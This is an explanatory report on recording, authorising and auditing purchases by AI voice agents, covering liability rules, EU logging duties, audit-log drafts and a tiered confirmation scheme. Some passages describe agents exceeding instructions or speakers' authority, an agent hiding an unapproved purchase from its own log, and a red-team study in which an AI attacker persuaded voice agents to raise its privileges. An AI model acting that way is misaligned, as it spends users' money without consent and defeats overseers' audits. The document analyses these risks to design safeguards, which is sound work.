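At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The provider chooses and tests the model, decides when it asks for confirmation, and can spread the cost of rare mistakes over many customers. The main objection is that some customers would give vague instructions, or lie about what they had said, and expect a refund. A recording would expose most of the lies but would not solve the problem of vague instructions.

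Some banks put the loss on the customer. Neely reports that Citi's new terms hold customers responsible for losses if they give an outside agent access to their account, even if they are hacked. Wells Fargo holds customers liable for whatever the agent does until the bank is notified that the agent's access has ended. This has some justification, since the customer chose the agent, could have set a lower limit and knows best what she wanted. Business payments already have a similar rule. Goodwin explains that when a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. But a business can negotiate that procedure and train its staff to use it, while Dana can't do either or inspect the model that misinterpreted her.

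The merchant usually has the best excuse, because it delivered what the agent ordered. That excuse fails if the merchant's own agent took the order or steered the customer towards worse terms. Wagman imagines an airline's agent that quietly removes checked bags from a family's booking. In Dana's case, the airline also knew the destination on her old ticket and could have asked why she was changing it.

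Banks already handle disputes and can absorb small losses, but they often see only the amount and the payee. Making them pay for mistakes they can't detect would mostly raise the price of banking, although it might also push them to demand better evidence from AI providers. American Express has voluntarily taken on some of this risk, and in November Kiplinger named it as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. The protection applies only to registered agents that the customer has authorised and that send proof of what the customer meant to buy.

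Wagman suggests assigning the loss in advance to whoever could most easily have prevented the harm. When the card industry introduced chips, it similarly made companies that hadn't adopted them pay for certain kinds of counterfeit fraud. For Dana's flight, the loss would probably fall on the AI provider, since its agent could easily have asked "Maine or Oregon?" But if Dana had approved a mandate that clearly showed Maine on a screen, she could have prevented the loss just as easily, and splitting it might be fairer.

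Any rule that makes AI providers pay when an agent "exceeds its instructions" has to define "instructions". If the word means the limits in the mandate, providers will rarely pay, because merchants and payment companies should already block purchases outside those limits. The agent will have made most of the remaining mistakes when it wrote the mandate. The attorney's proposal would therefore help people like Dana only if "instructions" meant the words they spoke and somebody had kept a record of them.

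## Logging rules for AI agents and what a log can prove

Few laws require anyone to keep a record of what Dana told her agent. The European Union's AI Act comes closest by requiring "high-risk" AI systems to produce automatic logs. But most travel and shopping agents fall outside that category, and the Act doesn't explicitly require the logs to include the user's words.

### The AI Act's logging duties

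The European Commission's official online text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the organisation using the system to monitor it. The listed purposes do not include settling a customer's complaint.

Article 12 specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. That log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Software that only checks whether a speaker is Dana isn't in this category.

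The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to keep its logs for at least six months. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, the companies that put the system on the market. Both duties cover only logs under their control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months is half the minimum for recorded trading calls in the United States. Dana would not have to keep logs herself, because the Act doesn't treat people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers.

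None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are regulated products or safety components of them. A system put on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A voice agent could lose this exemption if a new speech model counts as a significant change.

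### Which voice agents are high-risk

Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A voice agent that interviews and ranks job applicants, or one that decides over the phone who gets a loan, would probably be high-risk. An agent that only books flights or orders pizza would not be.

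Being part of a car, a regulated product, doesn't make Dana's agent a safety component. The July amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or automation. The exclusion would not apply if a failure could endanger someone, for instance because the agent also controlled the brakes. Even then, the AI Act leaves most of the requirements for cars to separate vehicle laws.

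A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. An assistant sold for "any task" could need a log, while an agent sold only for travel would not, even if both booked Dana's flight. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

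A log that satisfies Article 12 could still leave out the cause of a dispute. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what, or from misunderstandings that nobody corrects. A list of inputs, outputs and tool calls could show that Dana's agent requested PWM without showing that Dana and her passenger each assumed the other had checked the city.

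### Draft formats for agent logs

Article 12 doesn't prescribe a format, so engineers have proposed their own. Several have submitted drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, but it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with twelve required fields. Eight of them identify the entry, session, agent and agent version, and give the time, action type, action details and outcome. Another field records the level of identity checking, and one records whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The last two link the entry to the previous one. High-risk systems must write one entry before each payment, containing the decision to allow it, and another afterwards with the result.

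The entries form a hash chain, in which each contains a fingerprint of the one before:

*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = SHA-256(entry<sub>*n*−1</sub>),

where *h*<sub>*n*</sub> is the fingerprint stored in entry *n*. Suppose entry 7 covers Dana's booking and an employee later alters it. Its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 8. The employee can correct entry 8, but then entry 9 doesn't match, and so on to the end of the log.

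Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints. Signatures stop an intruder who lacks the signing key, but not a company that holds it. It is safer to give the latest fingerprint to an outside party at regular intervals. If the company then rewrites the log, the outsider's copy won't match the new version. Sharif recommends storing a fingerprint of each session in a separate system, but makes signatures and outside timestamps optional.

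Privacy law may give a user the right to have an entry erased. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a marker that keeps the original fingerprint, so the rest of the chain still works. An auditor could see that the company deleted something and gave privacy as the reason, but would need other evidence that a user had requested the deletion.

To protect privacy further, the format bans raw inputs and the details of tool calls from the log and stores only their fingerprints, so an auditor could not read "PWM" in Dana's log. For the auditor to see it, the company would have to keep the original request in a separate system, which the format permits but doesn't require. Developers should also be wary of the draft's legal claims. It is dated 19 August 2026 but still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, and it cites Article 12 for a requirement to follow recognised standards,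 but the article contains no such requirement.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want several parties to keep records instead of relying on one log. They propose four types:

- interaction records, such as Dana's instruction or her approval
- action records, made where the action takes effect, such as at the airline
- delegation records, for instance when her agent hands the search to a travel company's agent
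- authorisation transition records, such as an increase in her limit from $400 to $529.

A shared identifier links the records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that it could also let companies trace a user's activity across services. They acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. That version of their draft expired in November 2026.

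Neither draft has a field for the audio of an instruction or the source of its transcript. Sharif's optional input fingerprint could be computed from a recording, but the entry would not show whether the input was audio or text, which program wrote the text, or whether the agent used that text. This omission is serious for voice agents because a transcript can differ from what the model heard. Developers could add their own fields, but other companies' auditing tools might not recognise them.

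A third draft, known as AIMS, has more backing because it comes from an IETF working group. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the seven minimum fields AIMS sets for an audit record include the requested action but not details such as the recipient of an email. A log that met this minimum could show that Dana's agent changed a flight without showing the new destination.

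### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao starts from the claim that a company makes about its agent and asks which records could settle it. A claim is auditable if it specifies four things in advance:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period covered
- the records needed, who writes them, and that the auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

An auditor can reject the claim "Our agent is safe" without opening a log, because it specifies none of these. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if the records show that they cover every action and that every action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must say which record is missing.

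Zhao illustrates the method with a hypothetical firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". That is too vague to check, so Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under the policy, each of these emails needs a grant, which is a permission issued by a separate authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must have approved it beforehand.

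The auditor needs the agent's own log, the authorisation server's list of grants, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. The firm's settings are not enough because they show only what the agent could do, not what it did. All three records agree for one email. The server logged a user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same attachment to the approved recipient four seconds later.

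On 6 March the agent sent another attachment to a press address. The agent's log includes a confirmation in the chat interface under the user's account, and the gateway's record shows the delivery. But the server has no matching grant. If the server's list is complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim about the whole month.

The confirmation could still be genuine, and a court applying UETA could accept it as evidence that the user approved sending the email. But it doesn't satisfy this policy, which requires a grant.

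A third email also has no grant on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its files. The verdict for this email is undecidable, because the grant may have been in the lost log. Zhao would report the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping. The gateway also lists a fourth email from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account, so the auditor can't decide that one either.

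### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Zhao argues that companies can't support such claims without an independent record of the agent's actions. For example, Dana's agent might make two purchases in December, both with her approval. Or it might also make a third without approval and leave it out of the log. The log would be identical in either case, so an auditor who reads nothing else must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if there was a third purchase, and "contradicted" would be wrong if there wasn't, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Dana's bank statement would show any third purchase.

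The evidence must also tie the approval to the exact details of the action. An approval to "change the flight" could cover a flight to Portland, Oregon or Portland, Maine, so the approval must specify the airport and price, as in "PWM, $529". Someone other than the agent must record the approval, because the agent could log one that the user never gave.

The remaining condition is that auditors check completeness separately from integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the stored entries. A signed chain of three entries passes every integrity test even if a fourth was never recorded. In an experiment Zhao cites, researchers left entries out of an agent's log or inserted false ones. A hash chain kept by the agent's own software detected none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside that software detected all of them.

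Zhao proves that support is impossible without these conditions, but only under explicit assumptions. Zhao assumes that the agent and the team running it may omit actions from their log but never invent them. Zhao also assumes that outside parties accurately record everything that passes through them, that nobody can tamper with their records, and that an approval from a signed-in account always comes from its owner.

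Some of these assumptions could easily fail. If the passenger picked up Dana's unlocked phone and tapped "approve", the server would record an approval from Dana. If the mail gateway attributed a person's email to the agent, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the agent had broken the policy. The impossibility results depend more on the agent's ability to hide an action, and would not apply if, say, Dana's bank blocked every purchase missing from the agent's log.

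The proofs also concern verdicts that can never be wrong, and courts don't require that much certainty. Leggatt used conflicting memories and some arithmetic to decide what Ashley had said in the pub. A judge could likewise find that Dana had probably approved a purchase, even if the only evidence was the agent's own log. A court may therefore be able to decide a case that is "undecidable" in Zhao's sense. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real agents, so it is unclear how often auditors would reach that verdict.

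### "Every purchase was approved aloud by the account holder"

Suppose the company behind Dana's agent made this claim. To make it auditable, the company could limit it to purchases the agent charged to her card in December 2026. It could then adopt a policy for each purchase. The agent must read out the item and total, the account holder must say yes, and a separate server must then issue a grant for that item and total before the agent may buy.

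| Record | Who writes it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Dana's bank | Every purchase charged to the card, with the payee and amount |
| Order | The merchant | What the agent bought, such as a flight to PWM |
| Grant | An authorisation server outside the control of the team that runs the agent | Approval of the exact item and total before the purchase |
| Recording, with times | Ideally a separate recorder, such as one run by the carmaker | What the agent asked and what somebody answered |
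| Voice match | Ideally a separate identity service | How closely the voice resembled the account holder's |
| Action log | The company behind the agent | When the agent committed to the purchase, and which grant and recording it relied on |

The bank's list is used to check whether the log is complete, but it would also include things Dana bought herself. Giving the agent its own card number would separate its purchases from hers. Purchases with airline miles or gift cards would not appear on the list, so the claim should cover only card payments.

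Dana's flight would contradict the claim because the agent never read out "Maine" or "$529" and the server issued no grant. If the server's list of grants is complete, the auditor can reach this verdict without working out who said "yeah, do it", even after the company has deleted the recording.

The audit would be harder if the agent had read out the details, the passenger had answered, and the server had issued a grant. The order, payment and grant would all match, and only the voice match could reveal the problem. If the voice-match score were near the threshold, the auditor could not decide the claim. A good clone of Dana's voice could lead the auditor to support a false claim.

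The word "aloud" also makes the claim harder to prove. A grant can show that someone approved a purchase, but the auditor needs a recording to know that they approved it aloud. If the company claimed only that the account holder approved every purchase, it could rely on a fingerprint check on her phone and store much less of her household's speech.

Even complete records would not show what Dana understood when she said yes. The verdict covers only whether the agent followed the company's policy, so it would not settle who should pay for the flight.

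### The burden on small developers

Small companies may be unable to afford all this, but the EU's July amendment didn't change the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26. It only lets smaller firms use a simplified form for their technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the evidence that small firms are likely to lack.

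Storing the log should be cheap. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per entry. An agent that made 1,000 purchases a day and logged two entries of that size for each would produce about 23 gigabytes in six months, which fits on an ordinary memory card. Recordings would take up more space. Running an authorisation server, obtaining records from banks and merchants, and paying someone to compare them would probably cost more than storage.

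Small developers don't have to build all of this themselves. Banks and airlines already record payments and orders, and a developer could rent an authorisation service. Zhao also suggests letting a person approve a batch of actions at once, such as a week's groceries, as long as the grant defines what the batch includes.

Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 also agreed that no single actor can make AI agents reliable and secure, and they spread the responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. Their ten principles for managing the risks of agents include auditability, traceable identity and human oversight as separate principles. They found that some principles are much easier to put into practice than others, and that chains of agents from different suppliers still need research. Dana's booking could involve such a chain if her agent passed it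 to a travel company's agent.

Sharing the work may make small firms dependent on larger competitors that run the authorisation servers, and a big airline may have little interest in matching its records with a start-up's. These are good reasons to make the formats open and to require less evidence for buying a coffee than for booking a flight, but weaker reasons to exempt small developers altogether, since a wrong $529 booking costs Dana the same whoever wrote the software.

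## What the cases share and the rules they suggest for voice agents

Each of the eight cases deals with part of Dana's problem, but none provides a complete set of rules for a voice agent.

| Case | What the record contains | Who makes it | How the speaker confirms | How long it lasts | Who loses if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech models | Audio, transcripts and tool calls, if the developer stores them | The developer's software | Only if the developer adds a step | The developer decides | The user, who can't show that the model misheard |
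| Oral promises | Often nothing, sometimes a private tape | Either party | By agreeing aloud; some contracts need a signature | No general duty to keep it | Whoever has to prove the promise |
| Trading calls | The conversation about the trade | The broker or dealer | No set procedure | One year in the US, five to seven in the EU | The customer in a dispute; the firm may also face a fine |
| Telephone consent | A verification call, or for some debits a written notice | An independent verifier for phone switches, the company for debits | By answering set questions, or agreeing aloud | Two years, sometimes counted from the end of the permission | The company |
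| Read-back | Cockpit audio, or a written hospital order | The aircraft's recorder, or a nurse | The listener repeats the instruction and the speaker corrects it | Two or 25 hours for cockpit audio | Investigators, and people whom their findings might have protected |
| Alexa | Requests, transcripts and actions | Amazon | Aloud, with an optional code | Depends on the customer's settings | Usually the customer |
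| Payment mandates | Signed limits or a signed order, without the user's words | The user's device or the AI provider, and the merchant | By approving the text | AP2 leaves this to others | The merchant if there is no mandate, the user if nobody kept her words |
| EU logging rules | Events in high-risk systems | The system's own software | No rule on this | At least six months | Anyone who needs to reconstruct what happened |

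### What recurs

In most of the cases, more serious actions require stronger proof. Dana can change a flight by talking but would need to sign something to buy a house, and Nacha's rules are stricter for recurring debits than for single ones. Aviation is a partial exception, because pilots often don't read back short but critical clearances.

The strictest systems also give the record to someone who doesn't profit from the action, such as the phone companies' verifiers. This is less common. Brokers record their own customers, and Amazon holds Alexa's history. Zhao suggests that standards name a second record-keeper for every class of consequential action, and that this party keep only the details an auditor needs.

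People also usually get a chance to object, either during a read-back before the action or after it, when they receive a written notice. A voice agent needs both, because a driver who misses the word "Maine" in the read-back may notice it on a receipt after she parks.

### Where the cases conflict

The cases conflict most over how long to keep recordings. Some of the variation makes sense because people discover some mistakes much sooner than others. But American regulators chose one year for trading calls, while European regulators chose five for much the same calls, and European privacy law pushes companies to delete recordings they no longer need. No single retention period would suit a voice agent that handles both purchases and requests for music.

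The cases also differ on who should lose when there is no record. Phone companies have to prove consent, whereas Blue had to prove Ashley's promise. The phone companies' rule suits voice agents better because the company, not Dana, decides whether to record. The rule would be unfair, however, if Dana had deleted the recording herself.

### A scheme in three tiers

The following scheme is an inference from the cases. No regulator has adopted it, and nobody has tested it on real users.

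| | Easily reversed acts | Acts that spend money or send messages | Acts that are hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Setting an alarm, placing a free hold on a seat | Booking a flight, buying groceries, texting a friend | Signing a car lease, wiring savings, giving someone access to an account |
| Log | Time, account, exact request, result, and how things stood before | The same, plus the recording, what the agent read out, who answered, the voice-match score, the total or message, the user's limits, the grant and the other party's reply | All of these, plus the written terms, the identity check and an independent verifier's record |
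| Confirmation | None beforehand; the agent says what it did and accepts "undo" | The agent reads out the main details, waits for a yes and sends a receipt | The user hears the terms, sees them in writing and approves them on a device that checks her identity; an independent party verifies this |
| Retention | 30 days | Two years | Two years after the agreement ends, and at least five years in total |
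| If the record is missing | The company restores the earlier state | The company pays to correct the mistake, unless someone else's record shows that the user approved the details | The agent doesn't act; if it already has, the company treats the act as unauthorised |

Thirty days gives people time to notice that an agent ignored a request. The two-year period comes from phone carrier changes and bank debits, the cases most like a consumer agreeing to a purchase. The five-year minimum matches the American telemarketing rule. These periods are judgements, and a European regulator might reasonably consider two years too long for a coffee order. Users should be able to delete a recording early, after a warning that they may need it. The company would keep the action log, and the missing recording would no longer count against the company.

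The rule in the last row would apply only if a company accepted it in its terms or a legislature imposed it, because courts generally expect the person making a claim to prove it.

People can easily overestimate how many acts are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for full restoration: someone saved the earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When they tested files that somebody had edited after an agent did, restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight cases. A voice agent undoing a change to a shared calendar could erase a colleague's entry in the same way, so it should check for later changes first.

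Ordinary software should assign the tier based on the request's most serious effect. A calendar entry that emails invitations to six people is also a message. The software should treat any action it doesn't recognise as hard to undo, as Waghmare and Sufi's system does.

### Published proposals

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also has three tiers, but its middle one is looser. The agent notifies the user of a medium-risk action and gives them perhaps 30 seconds to cancel it. That may work for someone looking at a screen, but Dana could easily miss the notice while changing lanes, so a voice agent should wait for an answer.

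Other proposals are stricter. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those that are irreversible, which an agent should never take on its own. They count deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible because people who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also treats moving funds as irreversible.

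They have a point, but people send messages and buy things every day, and having to use a second device each time would remove most of the benefit of using voice. Card purchases are also often refundable. Messages and purchases can reasonably go in the middle tier, provided that bank transfers, confidential messages and expensive non-refundable tickets go in the strictest one.

People will disagree about borderline cases. When Sufi, with help from an AI model, reviewed the draft classes for 148 software tools, he agreed with 75 and put 67 in a more serious class.

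A voice agent could also ask too many questions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rule to recordings of an older agent doing 1,209 ordinary test tasks. Under the rule, the agent would have asked for approval 1,904 times and interrupted 651 of the 770 tasks it completed successfully. A voice agent should therefore ask once about a finished order instead of at every step.

Proposals for voice agents are less complete. *Why Are Conversational Assistants Still Black Boxes?* (2023) describes a working prototype that produced audit trails for Mycroft, an open-source voice assistant. It concludes that existing technology is good enough, but that the companies supplying an assistant's apps would have to report where their data came from. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, used an AI attacker to test voice agents in simulated banks, IT help desks and logistics firms. Restricting the agents' access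 to databases stopped the attacker from bypassing identity checks, but the attacker could still persuade some agents to give it greater privileges. This is a good reason to have a separate server issue grants, since a caller can't persuade a server.

### Dana's booking in the middle tier

Before it books anything, the agent should say:

"You'd be flying to Portland, Maine, on Thursday. The total is $529, which is $129 over your $400 limit. Do you want to book it?"

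Dana would probably answer, "No, Oregon." That corrects a detail but doesn't authorise a purchase. The agent has to find a flight to Oregon and ask again. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies this rule to customer-service agents. Each confirmation covers one action, can be used only once, and no longer applies if the action changes.

The agent should also be careful with questions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes instructions for reviewing agents' work, under which a question never counts as authorisation, "however enthusiastic". That rule is too strict for speech, because "Can you move my flight?" is usually a request. But the agent can safely start by searching for flights, and buy one only if the user confirms.

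Suppose instead that Dana says yes and complains two days later. The record might look like this:

| Time | Entry | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:01:31 | Original instruction, with a link to the recording and the $400 limit | The agent's software |
| 14:01:52 | The agent's question, played to the end | The agent's software |
| 14:02:03 | "Yes, book it", with a voice-match score of 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80 | A separate identity service |
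| 14:02:05 | Grant for one change to PWM at $529 | The authorisation server |
| 14:02:09 | Request sent to the airline: PWM, $389 fare, $140 fee | The agent's software |
| 14:02:12 | Ticket issued: PWM, $529 | The airline |
| 14:02:15 | Receipt sent to Dana's phone | The agent's software |

A reviewer would conclude that Dana probably gave both the instruction and the answer, since the voice match is well above the threshold and nobody alleges an imitation. The recording shows what she said and heard. She authorised a flight to Maine for $529, because the question included the state and the fact that the price exceeded her limit. The airline's entry confirms that the agent did what she had approved. Even if Dana wasn't listening, the reviewer would have little reason to blame the agent.

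If the passenger had said yes, the score should have been low and the server should have refused the grant. If the server had issued the grant anyway, the reviewer would find that Dana hadn't authorised the change, and the company would have to pay.

The receipt should include a reference number and a way to dispute the booking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only one clearly described how someone could challenge an action. To remedy this, the paper proposes using the same identifier in the developer's log and in the simpler record the customer sees, so that both refer to the same event.

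### How much space this takes

The agent's question takes about ten seconds to say. Compressed to 24 kilobits per second, it occupies

10 seconds × 24 kilobits per second ÷ 8 bits per byte = 30 kilobytes.

A recording of two minutes of conversation around a booking would take 360 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit in 360 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold. A company might prefer uncompressed audio for voice matching, because compression discards some detail. Ten seconds of uncompressed audio would take 320 kilobytes at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample, and the million bookings would still fit on one large hard drive. Privacy and the risk of a leak are better reasons for deleting recordings than storage space.

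### An instruction from months ago

In March, Dana tells her agent, "Whenever my Thursday meeting in Portland moves, change my flight to match, and keep it under four hundred." The meeting moves in November while she is asleep. The instruction is useless if the agent has to wait for her to approve the new flight.

One solution is to put the March instruction in the strictest tier, since a single misunderstanding could cause many wrong bookings. Dana would approve the written terms on her phone, including which Portland she meant and whether the $400 covered fees. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a suitable structure, in which the user signs a long-term permission with a scope, a schedule and a fixed expiry date. The agent can't spend money directly with this permission, but the system uses it to create a short-lived permission for each task.

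The agent could then book a $350 flight without waking Dana and send her a receipt, but it would have to ask her before booking one for $529. The log for each booking should include the calendar change that triggered it and a link to the March instruction. As with Nacha's standing authorisations, the retention period for the March recording should start only when Dana ends the instruction. Xu and colleagues recommend that stored memories retain their source, date, owner and revisions. If the agent had kept only the summary "Dana flies to Portland for under $400", nobody could tell that the instruction depended on a meeting.

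The scheme works less well if Dana's life has changed. Suppose she left her job in June but never removed the old meetings from her calendar. The agent books the $350 flight, every check succeeds, and the records show she authorised it, so she pays for a flight she doesn't need. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "authorization decay" and suggests setting time limits on permission and occasionally asking the user to renew it. It also warns that asking too often leads people to grant broad, permanent approval. For flights, asking every six months might be a sensible compromise, and Dana should be able to cancel the instruction aloud at any time.

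### An instruction on someone else's account

Dana's husband, Sam, tells the kitchen speaker, "Move Dana's flight to Friday." The agent recognises his voice. Dana may have asked him to do this over breakfast, which would be valid permission, but the agent has no record of it.

Dana could list in advance what Sam may do, such as buying groceries for up to $150. Because flights aren't on the list, the agent would send the question to her phone. In the meantime it could place a free hold on a Friday seat, which is easy to reverse. If Dana is in surgery and the hold expires, refusing Sam could do more harm than trusting him. Dana could have guarded against this by giving him permission to change her travel in an emergency, whereas better records would not solve the problem.

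The language model should not enforce these permissions by itself. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests situations in which one person asks for something that another person controls, and the second person has approved it, rejected it or not decided. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall in English, handled 76 per cent of the English versions of these cases correctly.

*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in simulated conversations with groups of two to seven people. In 22 to 72 per cent of the sessions with tools, depending on the voice agent, the agent took at least one action that it attributed to the wrong person or that exceeded the speaker's authority. In one session, a restaurant customer asked about a reservation they had no access to, and the agent looked it up under another customer's name. The software accepted whatever name the agent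 supplied. The conversations were designed to be difficult, so a couple in a kitchen would probably cause fewer errors. Even so, the authorisation server should get the speaker's identity from a separate service or from an approval on a phone.

*Homebot* (2026) describes a home assistant that uses voice matching as a "lightweight" signal of which family member is speaking. A voice match is enough for the assistant to choose the right playlist, but not enough for it to spend Dana's money.

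The household also has to decide who can see the records. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that users should be able to see what an agent did and under whose authorisation, but in a shared home this could expose other people's conversations. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a parent orders a birthday present and asks the agent to keep it secret from their daughter. A purchase history that everyone could read would spoil the surprise. Dana, who pays the bill, could see each shop and amount straight away but access Sam's recording only if she disputed a charge.
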